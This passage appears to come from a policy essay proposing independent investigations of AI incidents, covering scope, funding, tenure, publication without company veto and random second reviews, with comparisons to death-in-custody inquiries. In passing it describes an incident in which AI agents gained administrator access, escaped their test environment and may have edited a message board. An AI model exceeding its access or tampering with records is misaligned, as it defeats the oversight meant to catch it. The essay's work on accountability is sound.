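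METR's proposal covers how the agents behaved, which safeguards were active, how training produced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned remedies would work. An investigator who set the scope could add the decisions of the people who set up and supervised the test. The investigator would use the evidence to set the dates, from the first related warning until the last affected system was secure. If the company refused a request, the published report would record the refusal.

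Zhao offers a useful method for these investigations. Before looking at any records, the investigator writes down the exact claim to be tested, the period it covers, the records that would settle it, who wrote them, and the rule for deciding. For example, to test the claim that no manager knew of an agent's internet access before a test resumed, the investigator would need the alerts, the approvals and the managers' messages. If the messages from that week were missing, the investigator should report the claim as "undecidable" and identify the missing records. This prevents an investigator from treating missing evidence as proof of innocence. But the method is better suited to testing conclusions than to the early search, when nobody yet knows which claims matter.

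Companies could fairly object that an unlimited inquiry may expose unrelated secrets and occupy engineers who are still repairing the damage. A judge could settle disputes about relevance. METR also suggested a narrower first inquiry to establish basic facts quickly, since a full one might take weeks or months.

### Money, computing power and tenure

Mayor Hylan could not dictate Charles Norris's findings, but he could refuse him a pathologist during an epidemic. An AI investigator needs computing power as well as staff. METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days, and ninety days at that rate would cost about $6 million. A longer inquiry would probably spend less per day, but few non-profits could afford even a fraction of $6 million.

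A levy on all large developers could pay for investigations in advance, so that no company's payment depended on a particular case. The investigator would control the money and could buy computing power from several suppliers. The lead investigator would keep the post until the report was published, unless a panel with no stake in the case found misconduct or incompetence.

That exception matters because secure tenure can protect bad work, as it protected Charles Smith's in Toronto. Lawmakers could also abolish the levy, so the arrangement would protect an investigator better from companies than from a hostile government.

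### Publication without a veto

Sheriff Moore could enter "accident" on a death certificate after Omalu had concluded that the death was a homicide. An AI company with broad redaction rights has less power, but it can still remove material that embarrasses it.

Under a better rule, the investigator would choose the publication date and the wording. The company could ask a judge or another neutral official to remove specific passages, such as instructions for exploiting an unfixed weakness. The official would have a fixed number of days to decide, and the published report would describe the type of material removed. The investigator could also file a digital fingerprint of the uncut report so a court could later confirm which version was the original.

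Publication does not force anyone to act. In September 2026, the NTSB called the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The recommendations followed the midair collision that killed 67 people near Washington. The NTSB could not make the FAA require the warning system the NTSB wanted, but the public could see that the FAA had not agreed and why the NTSB objected.

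Publishing a precise account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack. Delaying publication until a set date would reduce that risk. A company might also share less with an investigator whose report it could not edit, so investigators need the legal power to demand evidence as well as the right to publish.

### Random second reviews

Each year, an outside body would randomly select cases for review from closed AI incidents, including those a company had dismissed as minor. Unlike Maryland's audit of restraint deaths, these reviews would not depend on a scandal. New investigators would receive the original evidence without the first conclusion and, ideally, analyse it with different AI tools.

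Suppose 10 per cent of findings are wrong. The chance that 20 randomly chosen findings are all right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so 20 random reviews would include at least one wrong finding about 88 per cent of the time. In general, if a share p of findings is wrong, n random reviews include at least one wrong finding with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The number of reviews matters more than the percentage reviewed. The National Academies want death investigation offices to have 10 per cent of their cases reviewed. METR's survey of AI companies in May 2026 documented 44 incidents, so reviewing a tenth of them would mean about four reviews. With the same error rate, four reviews would have only a 34 per cent chance of including a wrong finding. While the number of investigated incidents is small, it would be better to review half of them or more.

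The formula assumes the register of incidents is complete. If a company leaves out its worst cases, the reviewers cannot draw them. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many, so companies could keep different registers of the same events.

It also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching at least one error in 20 reviews falls from 88 to 64 per cent. Even if 20 reviews found nothing wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. An outside body could measure the reviewers' skill by planting cases with known answers, much as Houston's laboratory does with its blind tests.

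Second reviews roughly double the work on each chosen case, and companies must keep the evidence until cases are drawn for review. A more serious problem is that the second reviewers may share the first team's mistaken theory, as may have happened with the internal second reviews in Maryland. Some reviewers should therefore come from outside the group of people AI laboratories usually work with.

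### Where the comparison with deaths weakens

Because AI evidence can be copied, second reviews should be more useful for AI incidents than second autopsies are for deaths. But a copy of a powerful model, unlike a tissue sample, is also a target for theft.

A county can hire a pathologist from a university or another state, but much of the knowledge about an unreleased model exists only inside the company that trained it. Commercial secrecy also makes incidents harder to investigate. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, where participants said that contracts typically prevent developers and the businesses using their models from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly blame the other when something goes wrong.

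AI investigators may need a party's own model to read its transcripts, whereas pathologists can read an autopsy report without a suspect's help. METR ran twelve automated searches over its full set of about 1,300 transcripts and had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches. Investigators could run the same search with models from two rival developers and plant known falsifications to see how many each model found, though models trained in similar ways might still make the same mistakes.

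The greatest difference between AI incidents and deaths in custody may be speed, since a full inquiry may take longer than the AI model stays in use. Deaths in custody are also rare enough that a state can investigate all of them, whereas AI agents produce hundreds of millions of transcripts. Most AI incidents will probably never get an independent investigation, so companies should not choose which ones do.

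### The Hugging Face investigation with these safeguards

| Safeguard | What it would probably have changed |
|---|---|
| Prompt notice | An outside body would have heard in early July that agents had gained administrator access, possibly before OpenAI resumed the tests. |
| Custody of evidence | Investigators could have checked whether agents had edited the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. |
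| Choice of investigator | The same three people might have done the work, but without worrying that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. |
| Scope | The managers would have had to explain the decisions of June 27 and July 7, and the inquiry would have covered the events of May and July 19. |
| Money and tenure | The investigators could have worked for longer than six days and used AI tools from another supplier. |
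| Publication | OpenAI would have needed a neutral official's agreement to limit the quotations or remove details of the main model's training. |
| Second review | If the case had come up in the draw, another team would have tested METR's conclusions on the same transcripts. |

The effect of prompt notice is the least certain. An outside body would have had two days at most to understand the notice and object before the tests resumed. A busy office might have filed it without acting on it.

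A second review is still possible if OpenAI has kept the transcripts, and a new team might be able to rerun the encrypted research model on isolated machines. For now, that team would need OpenAI's permission or a legal demand broad enough to cover the model.
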